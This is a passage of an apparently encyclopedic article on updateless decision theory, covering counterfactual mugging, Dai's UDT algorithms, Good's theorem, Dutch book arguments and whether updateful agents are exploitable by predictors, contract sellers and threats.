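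No-mega rewards the agent for what it would do if it met Omega, so the same part of the policy determines both payoffs. Prescribing a different act for each possibility, which usually lets a policy deal with both, therefore does not help here.

The online discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* raises a dilemma for the obvious reply, that the agent has met Omega and not No-mega. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, it should apparently update on the coin too. If it does not update at all, only its original prior matters, and No-mega may have had substantial weight in that prior.

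Defenders in the same discussion answer that a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, and that whoever sets it may stipulate the prior. In Nesov's case the prior covers only Omega's game and an even chance of heads. This seems fair, since any theory's verdict on any case would change if one could add predictors at will. But the case then shows only that updateless agents pay if they have this particular prior, and Nesov's agent never had it. It heard about the game and the result together, so it never knew about the game without also knowing the result.

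For an agent whose prior covers everything that might happen, the answer depends on how likely such predictors are. Commenters added a third predictor, which rewards agents for being willing to pay Omega. If it is exactly as likely as No-mega and offers the same prize, the two cancel out and the agent should pay. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a similar "many muggers" reply to a stranger who promises an enormous reward for a small payment. It argues that an agent can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if there are many other symmetric possibilities.

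In Nesov's case, however, symmetry can support either answer. If every predictor except Omega has an opposite, only her offer affects the decision, and the agent should pay. If Omega also has an equally likely opposite, who tosses a coin and rewards refusers on heads, the prizes cancel and only the $100 fee is left, so the agent should refuse.

One reason for giving Omega more weight than No-mega is that describing No-mega requires describing Omega's offer as well. Some priors halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. Omega has to be slightly more than twice as likely as No-mega for paying to be better, so two extra bits in No-mega's description would be enough. But the length of a description depends on the language used, and this argument is much less straightforward than the $4,950 calculation.

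The dependence on the prior is unusual because later evidence may not remove it. Two updateless agents could both become certain that Omega exists and No-mega does not. If one began with q at 0.2 and the other with q at 0.5, the first would pay and the second would refuse, although they now agree about every fact. Two updateful agents with the same history would both refuse.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *in defense of open minded udt* doubts that updateless agents have a special problem here, since any theory gives bad advice to an agent with a bad prior. For example, an ordinary Bayesian might start out confident that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples for life. But the Bayesian keeps avoiding apples because nothing it observes counts against such a God. The updateless agent refuses to pay because of No-mega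 even after its observations have ruled No-mega out, so it depends on its prior in a stronger way.

The same question arises without a rival. The 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. Omega will give the agent 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, provided the agent would have given up 1,000 if it was blue. The agent has been gathering evidence about the colour for years, and its estimate of the probability of red has gone up and down. A prediction market has also been tracking the question. Omega now reveals that the marble is blue. Because the stakes are equal, giving up the units is the better policy only if the probability of red was above one half. An agent whose estimate was once 0.6 and later 0.4 therefore gets opposite answers depending on which estimate it uses. This problem is hard to see in Nesov's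 version because a fair coin has only one plausible probability.

### The same choice without a benefactor

The case can seem contrived because nobody has any reason to behave like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no such figure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best to announce what he really believes. He cannot see Alice's face, but he knows very well how she thinks.

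If Alice has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that a card she keeps hidden must be high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. If she never shows her card, Bob has to say one half, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws.

| | Low card | High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
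| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Hiding a low card therefore corresponds to paying Omega. Alice gives up 25 cents now, and the only benefit is the 75 cents she would have saved if the card had been high. An updateful Alice looks at her low card and shows it, so she cannot keep secrets in this game.

LessWrong's entry credits the game to Scott Garrabrant, who prefers it to counterfactual mugging because the mugging feels like a trick, whereas Alice creates the situation herself by wanting to hide information. The game also makes the choice of prior less arbitrary. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all the possible situations. Alice can, because she knows the rules before she draws. But if she draws a low card, hiding it still costs her 25 cents that she will not get back.

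### Whether paying counts as winning

An agent that refuses to pay can accept that $4,950 is the correct value before the toss, that it would have signed a contract if anyone had offered one, and that refusing would have cost it $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But the coin landed tails and nobody offered a contract, so paying would now lose the agent $100 and benefit neither it nor anyone else it cares about. One commenter under Nesov's post asked which information the agent should judge from. Before the toss it would want to commit to paying, but after tails it would want not to have committed. The natural choice seemed to him to be the information the agent actually has.

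In the most popular reply in that thread, the agent is to imagine that Omega instead reports that the coin landed heads. She would have handed over $10,000, but she predicted that the agent would have refused to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort of person who pays. According to the reply, someone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when asked.

As another commenter showed, this wish proves little by itself. Suppose Omega says that she would have given the agent $100, but didn't because it would have refused to pay $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. The agent would again wish it were a payer, since it would be $100 richer, even though the bet is terrible at even odds. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent wishes it had the policy that does best on that outcome, and this doesn't show which policy is better overall. Comparing the policies overall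 requires the prior probabilities, and the refuser denies that they are still relevant once the coin has landed.

The argument for paying also places no limit on the loss. If utility is proportional to money, an agent should hand over $1,000,000 as readily as $100, provided the prize on heads would have been 100 times the payment. Commenters soon proposed versions in which Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people for the sake of some immense good that would have followed from heads. One reply was that anyone who seems to face such a choice is more likely to have gone insane. That is a good reason to distrust the situation, but it does not help someone who accepts Nesov's stipulation that Omega is honest and the agent knows it.

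According to LessWrong's entry, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if they imagine a world in which Omega regularly makes such offers. But they may be imagining repeated offers to the same person, who would eventually receive the reward, and Nesov excluded that case.

Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning". He was alluding to Yudkowsky's slogan that rationalists should win, which supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem better than it supports paying here. Payers do better than refusers by an average of $4,950 over both results of the toss, but among the agents whom Omega asks for money, refusers always end up $100 ahead.

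## The updateless rule, and why it still learns from experience

An updateless agent pays Omega after tails because it judges the whole policy of paying by the odds it gave the coin beforehand. The same procedure works for any decision problem. Let π be a policy, so that π(x) is the act it prescribes for the observation x. Let P_π(o) be the prior probability of the outcome o, supposing that the agent has policy π. The policy's expected utility is

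EU(π) = Σ P_π(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome, including those that the agent has since learned did not happen. The agent finds the policy π* for which this total is highest. On observing x, it does π*(x).

The agent uses its observation only at the end, to determine which line of the policy to carry out. The observation does not change any of the probabilities in the sum. The notation P_π does not specify whether the agent connects its policy with outcomes evidentially, causally or functionally.

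### Dai's algorithm of 2009

Dai came to this rule by asking how to program an agent. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The world is a larger program that runs S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. If S returns Y on input X, it does so everywhere the world program calls it on X. The choice also determines the output of any other subroutine that must logically give the same answer, such as a predictor's accurate model of the agent. S can therefore compare how the world program would run under different choices of Y.

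The agent may not know which program its world is, or be able to work out how that program would run. Dai therefore gave S a list of programs it cares about, a utility for each way in which the whole list might run, and a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the procedure out exactly. The intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs run in the way E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each possible output the algorithm computes

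EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

summing over every E, and it returns the Y with the highest total. Dai did not explain where M comes from, and described reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The algorithm therefore specifies what an agent should compute without giving a way to compute it.

S never sets the probability of anything to zero and scales up the rest. If a program never calls S on X and does not otherwise depend on the answer, it adds the same amount to the value of every output, so S can ignore it.

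Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. He swapped heads and tails, but this description uses Nesov's original labels. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the world program subtracts $100 if S("tails") is "pay". On heads, it adds $10,000 if Omega's forecast of S("tails") is "pay". When the coin lands tails, the agent receives the input "tails". Its answer to that input affects both branches, so it has to consider both. If Omega forecasts perfectly, an agent that pays ends up with $4,950 more on average than one that refuses.

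### The correction of 2010

The 2009 algorithm looks for the best output for the one input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing its outputs one at a time would end up with the best policy overall. In February 2010 he described a case in which it might not. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and then chooses A or B, without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters, and nothing otherwise.

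Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so both options look worthless and the copies end up with the same letter. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets paid.

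In the corrected version, which Dai called UDT1.1, each copy puts its number aside and compares the four possible policies.

| Act prescribed for copy 1 | Act prescribed for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, say in favour of A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Only then does each copy look up the act for its own number. In McAllister's notation, the intuition becomes M(f, E), where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and the algorithm maximises

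EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

before returning f*(X). This is the rule that opened the section, written for programs. The calculation does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f* need never calculate another expected utility.

Since Dai put no constraints on M, one could build an agent of the 2009 type that gets the $10. Copy 1 would have to believe that choosing A leads to different letters and choosing B to matching ones, and copy 2 would have to believe the opposite. But whoever gave the copies those beliefs would already have chosen the policy for them. Dai's correction makes the agent choose the policy itself. He offered it only for agents that share their code and preferences, and thought that coordination between agents that differ in either might need another approach. Four years later, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) listed policy selection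 as one of two recent insights that pointed to promising research.

### When the rule agrees with updating

Few decisions involve copies or predictors. In most others, an updateless agent and an updateful one do the same thing, and certain conditions guarantee this.

Suppose that the agent will make exactly one of several possible observations. The expected utility of a policy is then the average of what the agent can expect after each observation, weighted by the probability of making that observation:

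EU(π) = Σ P_π(x) × V(x, π)

Here V(x, π) is the expected utility of having policy π, given that the observation is x. The sum becomes much simpler under two conditions:

- (i) The chance of an observation does not depend on the policy. P_π(x) is then the same number, P(x), for every policy.
- (ii) The payoff after an observation depends only on the act prescribed for that observation. V(x, π) is then simply V(x, a), where a is the act π(x).

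If both hold, the expected utility of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × V(x, π(x))

Each prescribed act now appears in only one term of the sum, so the agent can find the best act for x without considering what it would do after any other observation. The best policy is the list of these best acts, one for each observation.

To compare them with an updateful agent's choices, take the term for one observation. Let h range over hypotheses about the world that do not depend on the act, and let U(a, h) be the utility of doing a if h is true. The updateless agent looks for the act that maximises

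P(x) × V(x, a) = Σ P(h and x) × U(a, h)

The updateful agent conditionalises first, which means dividing each P(h and x) by P(x). It then maximises

V(x, a) = Σ P(h | x) × U(a, h)

The totals differ only by the factor P(x), which is the same for every act and positive for any observation that the prior allows. Dividing by it therefore cannot change which act is best. When both conditions hold, an agent chooses the same act whether or not it conditionalises.

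The conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. For instance, if No-mega is as likely as Omega, condition (ii) fails, but updateless and updateful agents both refuse to pay.

The derivation also assumes that both agents connect choices with outcomes in the same way. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, the agent can make only one observation, so both conditions hold trivially. Updateless and updateful causal agents still disagree there, but only because one intervenes on its policy and the other on its act, so V is a different quantity in each calculation.

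### How the problem cases break the conditions

Parfit's hitchhiker violates condition (i). If the driver is right 99% of the time, an agent that would pay has a 99% chance of observing that it is in town, while an agent that would refuse has a 1% chance. Condition (ii) still holds, because the agent's payoff in town depends only on what it does there, and if the driver leaves it in the desert it gets nothing, whatever it would have done in town.

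Dividing by the probability of the observation is no longer harmless, because the divisor is different for each act:

| | Expected utility under the prior | Chance of reaching town | Expected utility given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $989,010 | 0.99 | $999,000 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 |

The updateful agent divides $10,000 by one hundredth, which puts refusing $1,000 ahead. The transparent boxes work the same way, since an agent's policy affects whether it sees a full box.

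Counterfactual mugging breaks condition (ii). The coin has an even chance of landing tails whatever the agent's policy is, so condition (i) holds. But the payoff on heads depends on the act that the policy prescribes for tails:

EU(π) = ½ × V(heads, π(tails)) + ½ × V(tails, π(tails))

Paying contributes $5,000 through the first term and −$50 through the second. An updateful agent that has seen tails counts only the second term. Likewise, in Alice's card game, what she loses with a high card depends on what she would have done with a low one.

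The two numbered copies also break condition (ii), because whether copy 1 gets its $10 depends on the letter that the policy prescribes for copy 2. The 2009 algorithm could go wrong here, since an agent can safely fill in its policy one line at a time only if the lines don't interact.

A case can also break both conditions at once. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming. She will send the program a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases: if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The letter explains this. An updateful evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because it reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal, for a loss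 of $100 million, while refusing would mean there was one, for a loss of $150 million.

Condition (i) fails because an agent that would pay gets the letter 99.6% of the time, while one that would refuse gets it 0.4% of the time. Condition (ii) fails because the agent's policy also affects what it can expect if no letter comes. A payer who gets no letter can infer that there is a scandal, while a refuser who gets none can infer that there isn't. Under the prior, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million, so an updateless evidential agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein use the case against evidential reasoning, and an ordinary causal agent would also refuse, since paying cannot prevent a scandal. But an evidential agent can avoid this loss by evaluating its policy under the prior, without giving up its view of acts and outcomes.

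### The urn

Dai used the urn from the first section, with its five red and five white balls, to show that his algorithm could reproduce Bayesian reasoning where such reasoning is appropriate. Before each draw, the agent states a probability r that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ r if the ball is red and log₂(1 − r) if it is white, so the best possible score is zero and a confident mistake scores far below that. The forecasts do not affect the draws, and each forecast affects only the score for its own draw, so both conditions hold.

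For the second draw, a policy needs a forecast r to use if the first ball was red, and another forecast s to use if it was white. Under the prior, the first two balls are both red with probability 2/9, both white with probability 2/9, and of different colours with probability 5/18 for each order. The expected score for the second draw is therefore

[2/9 × log₂ r + 5/18 × log₂(1 − r)] + [5/18 × log₂ s + 2/9 × log₂(1 − s)]

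Since r appears only in the first bracket, the agent can choose it without thinking about s. The bracket is at its maximum when the gain from raising r slightly equals the loss, that is, when

(2/9) / r = (5/18) / (1 − r)

which gives

r = (2/9) / (2/9 + 5/18) = 4/9

The denominator adds up to 1/2, the prior probability that the first ball is red. So in maximising a sum of prior-weighted scores, the agent divides by the probability of its observation, just as it would if it conditionalised. The same calculation gives s = 5/9.

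The gain from this is small because one ball is weak evidence. The policy has an expected score of about −0.991 on the second draw, against exactly −1 for an agent that always says 1/2. More draws provide better evidence. In a sample run in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the fifth red ball comes out on the seventh draw, and the agent then gives red a probability of zero for each of the last three draws. Dai added that the agent could get close to these forecasts by brute force, by generating random functions from past draws to forecasts, calculating the average score for each, and keeping the best.

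### Whether the agent ignores evidence

Despite its name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence. A policy assigns a separate act to every observation, so the agent can make different forecasts after different draws. An agent that ignored evidence would give red the same probability on all ten draws. When an updateless agent compares policies, however, it still includes the possibilities that its observation has ruled out.

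The agent also learns from long runs of evidence. Suppose that a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads nine times in ten or one that lands heads one time in ten. The agent watches ten tosses and sees eight heads. The prior probability of getting that exact sequence from the first kind of coin is 531,441 times the probability of getting it from the second. Both probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio affects which bet is best. The agent will therefore bet on the next toss as if it were practically certain that the coin favours heads. (Whether it can also learn that its prior was a bad one is a harder question.)

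An agent that pays Omega also has no doubt about how the coin landed. An ordinary bet on the coin satisfies both conditions, so after seeing tails the agent would stake any sum on tails. It would then pay Omega $100 because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

Critics may fairly find this combination strange. An updateful agent uses one set of probabilities at a time to guide everything it does. The updateless agent bets as if heads were impossible but pays as if heads had an even chance, so no single probability for heads explains both choices. Its policy prescribes its forecasts in the same way as its other acts. This answers the charge that it ignores evidence, but it loosens the usual connection between what an agent believes and what it does.

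### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a well-known Bayesian argument for gathering evidence before making a decision. He proved that if an agent can make an observation without giving anything up, observing first never has a lower expected utility than choosing immediately, and has a higher one if there is any chance that the observation will lead the agent to a better choice. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had already proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Graves extended the theorem in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* to observations that leave the agent uncertain of what it saw.

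The proof compares two quantities:

- choosing now: the maximum, over acts a, of Σ P(x) × V(x, a)
- observing first: Σ P(x) × the maximum, over acts a, of V(x, a)

An agent that observes before choosing can pick the best act for each finding, while an agent that chooses now has to pick the same act whatever the finding would be. Observing first therefore cannot lower the expected payoff. For example, the bet in the first section, which paid $9 for naming the colour of the second ball, is worth $4.50 to an agent that hasn't seen the first ball and $5 to one that has.

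Looking at the first ball increases the number of policies from two to four. The four include the original two, so the best of them cannot be worse than the best of the original two. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow generalize this to the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. They count doing the same thing whatever the answer as one kind of dependence. On their view, looking before choosing is rational only when it gives the agent this larger set of policies.

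For an updateful agent, free information is sometimes not worth having. Skyrms imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes once it has looked, so if the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, traces the failure to an assumption that the chance of each finding is the same whether or not the agent looks. That assumption is false here, because the box is probably full if the agent takes only that box without looking, and probably empty if the agent looks. When the policy includes the choice of whether to look, this is a failure of condition (i).

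A failure of condition (ii) can have the same effect. Even an updateful agent will agree to pay on tails if Omega asks for its decision before showing it the coin. If the agent sees the coin first, it will refuse after tails, and Omega will have predicted this. Seeing the coin first therefore costs the agent $4,950 in expectation.

An updateless agent can accept either offer without harm. After looking, it can still act as it would have without looking, and the predictor will have forecast that. But a predictor might reward people for not looking. In one of Schwarz's examples, the agent can find at most $1 if the predictor expected it to look out of the window, and at most $2 if she expected it not to. An updateless agent should then not look.

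Good's proof also assumes that the possible findings exclude one another, as does the derivation of the two conditions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance is accurate to within one place, so if the hand is at 52, the agent learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these three numbers are odd, so the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and loses because 52 is even. The agent loses in the same way wherever the hand points. A policy of betting the other way after each glance would gain 40 cents every time, but it is unclear whether an agent that can't tell exactly what it has learned could follow it.

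### A betting argument for conditionalising

Good assumed that the agent would conditionalise on what it observed. The best-known argument for doing so is based on exploitability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together lose it money whatever happens. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that an agent's probabilities at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. David Lewis extended the method to changes in probability over time, and Paul Teller made Lewis's proof public in 1973, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts.

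Suppose, in the urn example, that an agent plans to keep giving the second ball an even chance of being red after seeing a red first ball. Conditionalisation would require it to move to 4/9. A bookmaker knows this plan but knows no more about the balls than the agent does. He buys and sells tickets that pay $18 if the second ball is red.

1. Before the first draw, he buys a ticket from the agent for $8, on the understanding that he gets his money back and the ticket is void if the first ball is white. The agent thinks this fair, since 4/9 × $18 = $8.
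2. Also before the first draw, the agent bets him 50 cents at even odds that the first ball will be red.
3. If the first ball is red, he sells the agent a ticket of the same kind for $9. This is now a fair price by the agent's new probability of one half.

| | First ball red | First ball white |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket the agent sells | +$8.00 | void |
| Bet on the first ball | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Ticket the agent buys | −$9.00 | no sale |
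| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

If the first ball is red, the agent has sold one ticket and bought an identical one, so the colour of the second ball makes no difference. The agent loses 50 cents in every case. If its planned probability had been below 4/9, the bookmaker would have reversed each trade. In general, if conditionalising on E gives probability c and the agent plans to adopt q instead, the bookmaker can guarantee a win of P(E) times the gap between q and c for each dollar the ticket pays.

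He cannot do this to an agent that conditionalises. Each bet such an agent accepts after an observation has an expected value of at least zero given that observation. Its bets therefore also have an expected value of at least zero under the prior, which averages over the possible observations, so together they cannot lose money in every case.

The argument applies only to an agent that has a plan. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* concedes that an agent adopting a new probability only once it has seen the ball is not open to a Dutch book, however it arrives at that probability. The bookmaker has to know before the first draw which way to trade. In *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, Skyrms (1993) therefore evaluates an "epistemic strategy", meaning an agent's present prices for bets and a function from possible observations to its later prices. This function is a policy that assigns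 prices, rather than acts, to observations.

The betting argument for conditionalisation uses the prior to evaluate a whole policy, just as an updateless agent does. Both conditions hold once the bookmaker has fixed his bets. The agent's policy does not affect the balls, and what a bet pays after a red ball does not depend on what the agent would have bought after a white one. The best policy under the prior is therefore to accept the bets that a conditionalising agent would accept. In the hitchhiker and in counterfactual mugging, one of the conditions fails, and an agent that conditionalises and then chooses afresh does worse under the prior than one that keeps to the best policy. The objection that an agent foreseeably does badly by its own earlier standards thus supports updating beliefs in the betting case but counts against choosing afresh in the other two.

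Weinstein (2012) links planning to betting losses by showing that, in his model of belief change, an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. He also shows that an agent that almost always follows Bayes' rule is vulnerable only to small Dutch books, so occasionally departing from the rule need not cost much.

The bookmaker's victim still has a clearer complaint against its own policy than an agent that refuses to pay Omega has. The victim loses 50 cents whichever ball is drawn. The agent that refuses Omega keeps its money on tails and only misses a prize on heads, so it has no guaranteed loss.

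Dutch books that involve bets at different times are also open to some doubt. A similar one supports the Reflection Principle, which requires an agent that knows what probability it will later give to something to adopt that probability now. But a man who expects to be certain, after several drinks, that he can drive home safely should not be certain of it while sober. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the arguments that people should accept, including Lewis's, from those they can ignore. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test, arguing that it sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Without some such test, vulnerability to a foreseeable loss over time does not establish that an agent is irrational.

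Philosophers still use arguments of this kind. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that agents should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence no longer does, partly because dropping them would expose the agents to simple Dutch books. Yet he also thinks it insane to leave $1,000 behind in the transparent-box problem, so he does not consider a policy irrational just because it foreseeably makes an agent poorer.

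## The argument from exploitability, premise by premise

Updateful agents do badly in the hitchhiker case, the transparent-box problem and counterfactual mugging, but unlike the bookmaker's victim, they are not always certain to lose. Judging whether they are exploitable requires knowing what kind of loss they suffer and whether updating causes it.

### Sure losses, expected losses and changes of mind

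An agent suffers a sure loss if its choices leave it poorer however things turn out, when it could have avoided any loss by choosing differently. The standard example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap to an option it prefers, so after three swaps it has its original option and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) examines arguments that use such cases to defend rules of rational preference. In each case, an otherwise rational agent that breaks the rule pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions it would face.

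An agent suffers an expected loss if it loses on average, though it may get lucky and avoid the loss. This is a weaker objection than a sure loss because it depends on how one calculates the average. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that causal and evidential theorists disagree about that calculation, so a sure loss is a more convincing example.

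Dynamic inconsistency, or planning one act and later preferring another, need not leave an agent worse off. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, but afterwards it prefers to take both. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, most decision theorists do not find this a compelling objection, because by then the agent has lost its influence over what is in the box. An evidential agent has a similar reason to change its mind when the boxes are transparent and it sees what is in them. The argument therefore needs cases in which updateful agents end up worse off because they abandon their plans.

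### Selling a contract before the toss

Suppose that, unlike in Nesov's story, the agent learns about Omega's game before she makes her forecast. Someone offers it the contract described earlier, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega after tails. An updateful agent will buy it at any price below $4,950. At a price of $4,000, the results are as follows:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
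|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless agent, no contract | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Updateful agent, with the contract | +$6,000 | −$4,100 | +$950 |
| Updateful agent, no contract | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The buyer ends up $4,000 poorer than the updateless agent whichever way the coin lands. It has paid for a policy that the updateless agent follows for free, which looks a lot like a money pump.

But the agent does not regret the purchase in advance, and has no reason to, because the contract is worth more to it than the price, given that it can't trust itself to pay Omega. The price could also be far lower than $4,950. If several people were selling such contracts, or if a friend would hold a $1,000 deposit as a favour, the agent could bind itself for almost nothing. Its inability to keep to its plan can cost it at most $4,950 in this game, and it bears that full cost only if nobody offers it a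 contract.

### Selling a blindfold

An evidential agent will also pay to avoid information. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal whether the million is in the closed box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor reliably forecasts whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take.

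As in Skyrms's similar case, the agent expects that if it looks, it will take both boxes and find the closed one empty, so the agent will pay to avoid looking. With a perfect predictor, it gets $1,000 if it looks and $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so the experimenters could charge up to $999,000. An updateless agent can look for free, leave the $1,000 and still get the full $1,000,000.

A causal agent would not buy the blindfold. It takes both boxes whether or not it can see into them, so it leaves with $1,000. An evidential agent that paid $900,000 for the blindfold would still leave with $100,000, a hundred times as much. An agent can therefore be open to this kind of sale without doing badly.

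Isaacs and Levinstein do not think the purchase is especially damaging to evidential decision theory. The agent would rather commit its later self to one-boxing and keep the fee, but it can't. It is then quite sensible to pay a small sum to stop its later self from making what now looks like a bad choice.

### Threatening an agent that gives in

The buyers of the contract and the blindfold both get something they want. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent would be better off if the other party had never noticed it. A wealthy trading program faces a researcher who has a copy of its source code and can predict it perfectly. She has written a computer virus. Once released, it will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program sends her $100 million within a day. She is very cautious and will release the virus only if she is sure the program will pay.

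Once the virus is out, a causal agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million and pays. An evidential agent makes the same comparison, because it already knows about the release. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent uses its prior to compare the policies of paying and refusing, finds that refusers never receive the threat, and adopts the policy of refusing, so it loses nothing.

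The researcher does not have to be perfect. Suppose that she releases the virus whenever she forecasts payment, that her forecasts are right with probability p, and that the damage is exactly $150 million. The expected losses are

- paying: p × $100 million
- refusing: (1 − p) × $150 million

Refusing is the better policy if p is above 60%. But an imperfect researcher will sometimes release the virus by mistake, and an updateless agent will then lose $50 million more than if it had paid.

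This is the most worrying of the three cases. The updateful agent gets nothing for its $100 million, and the researcher profits by creating the situation. The researcher doesn't need to warn the agent in advance either, since only the researcher has to look ahead.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that these cases support runs roughly as follows:

1. An updateful agent can foresee that it will choose afresh after its observation, whatever it has planned.
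2. It therefore pays for protection, or forgoes gains, that an updateless agent keeps.
3. A loss that an agent can foresee and avoid is a defect of rationality.
4. The defect in these cases lies in choosing afresh on new information.

If all of this is correct, a rational agent chooses a policy by its prior and keeps to it.

### Whether looking ahead is enough

A natural reply is that a sensible agent doesn't make plans that it will later abandon. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. A naive agent assumes that its later self will follow whatever plan it makes now.

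Sophistication is a good defence against simple money pumps. An agent with circular preferences can see that a series of swaps will leave it with less money, and decline the first one. Oesterheld and Conitzer rejected a simpler version of their case for this reason. In that version, the seller sells a causal agent a box and then charges it a fee to undo the purchase, but an agent that foresees the second step may not buy the box.

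In the cases about contracts and blindfolds, however, the sophisticated agent is the one that pays. A naive agent would turn down the contract because it would expect to pay Omega anyway. It would then refuse after tails, and Omega would have predicted this, so the agent would get nothing on heads. The sophisticated agent buys the contract and is better off by $950 on average if the price is $4,000. The updateless agent averages $4,950, so looking ahead removes only part of the loss. Looking ahead helps even less against the virus, because a sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself can foresee the demand and still expects to give in.

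The requirement of foresight also limits what the argument can show. In Nesov's original story, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have made a plan or bought a contract. Refusing to pay there does not fit Gustafsson's description of a money pump, because the agent didn't know what decisions it would face. Concluding that it should pay anyway requires the further premise that an agent ought to act as it would have planned to act if it had known about the game, and the sales do not directly support that premise.

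### "Why aren't you rich?"

The claim that updateless agents do better is a version of an old argument for one-boxing. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, one-boxers reliably leave with more money, so they can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Isaacs and Levinstein give a careful version of this argument, adapted from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. In their version, everyone can see that one option has a higher average return than another. That option therefore foreseeably does better, and a theory that recommends the other commits its followers to doing worse.

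Causal theorists reply that this compares the wrong people. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among people who walk into a room containing only $1,000, and also among people who walk into a room containing $1,001,000. One-boxers are richer overall only because they tend to walk into rooms containing the larger sum.

When the boxes are transparent, an evidential agent can make the same reply, and can see which room it is in. Among agents that have received the researcher's threat, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose at least $150 million. Among all agents that she might have threatened, refusers do better. An updateless theorist averages over everyone who might have met the predictor, whereas an updateful theorist averages only over those who have seen what the agent has now seen. Choosing between these groups is the same as choosing between the prior and the posterior,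 which is what the two sides disagree about, so comparing bank balances can't settle the matter by itself. The comparison does show that the updateful agent would have preferred the other policy by the standards it held before its observation.

Isaacs and Levinstein turn the argument from exploitability on evidential decision theory, using a case with no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell and forgets the first before the second begins. In each round, a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

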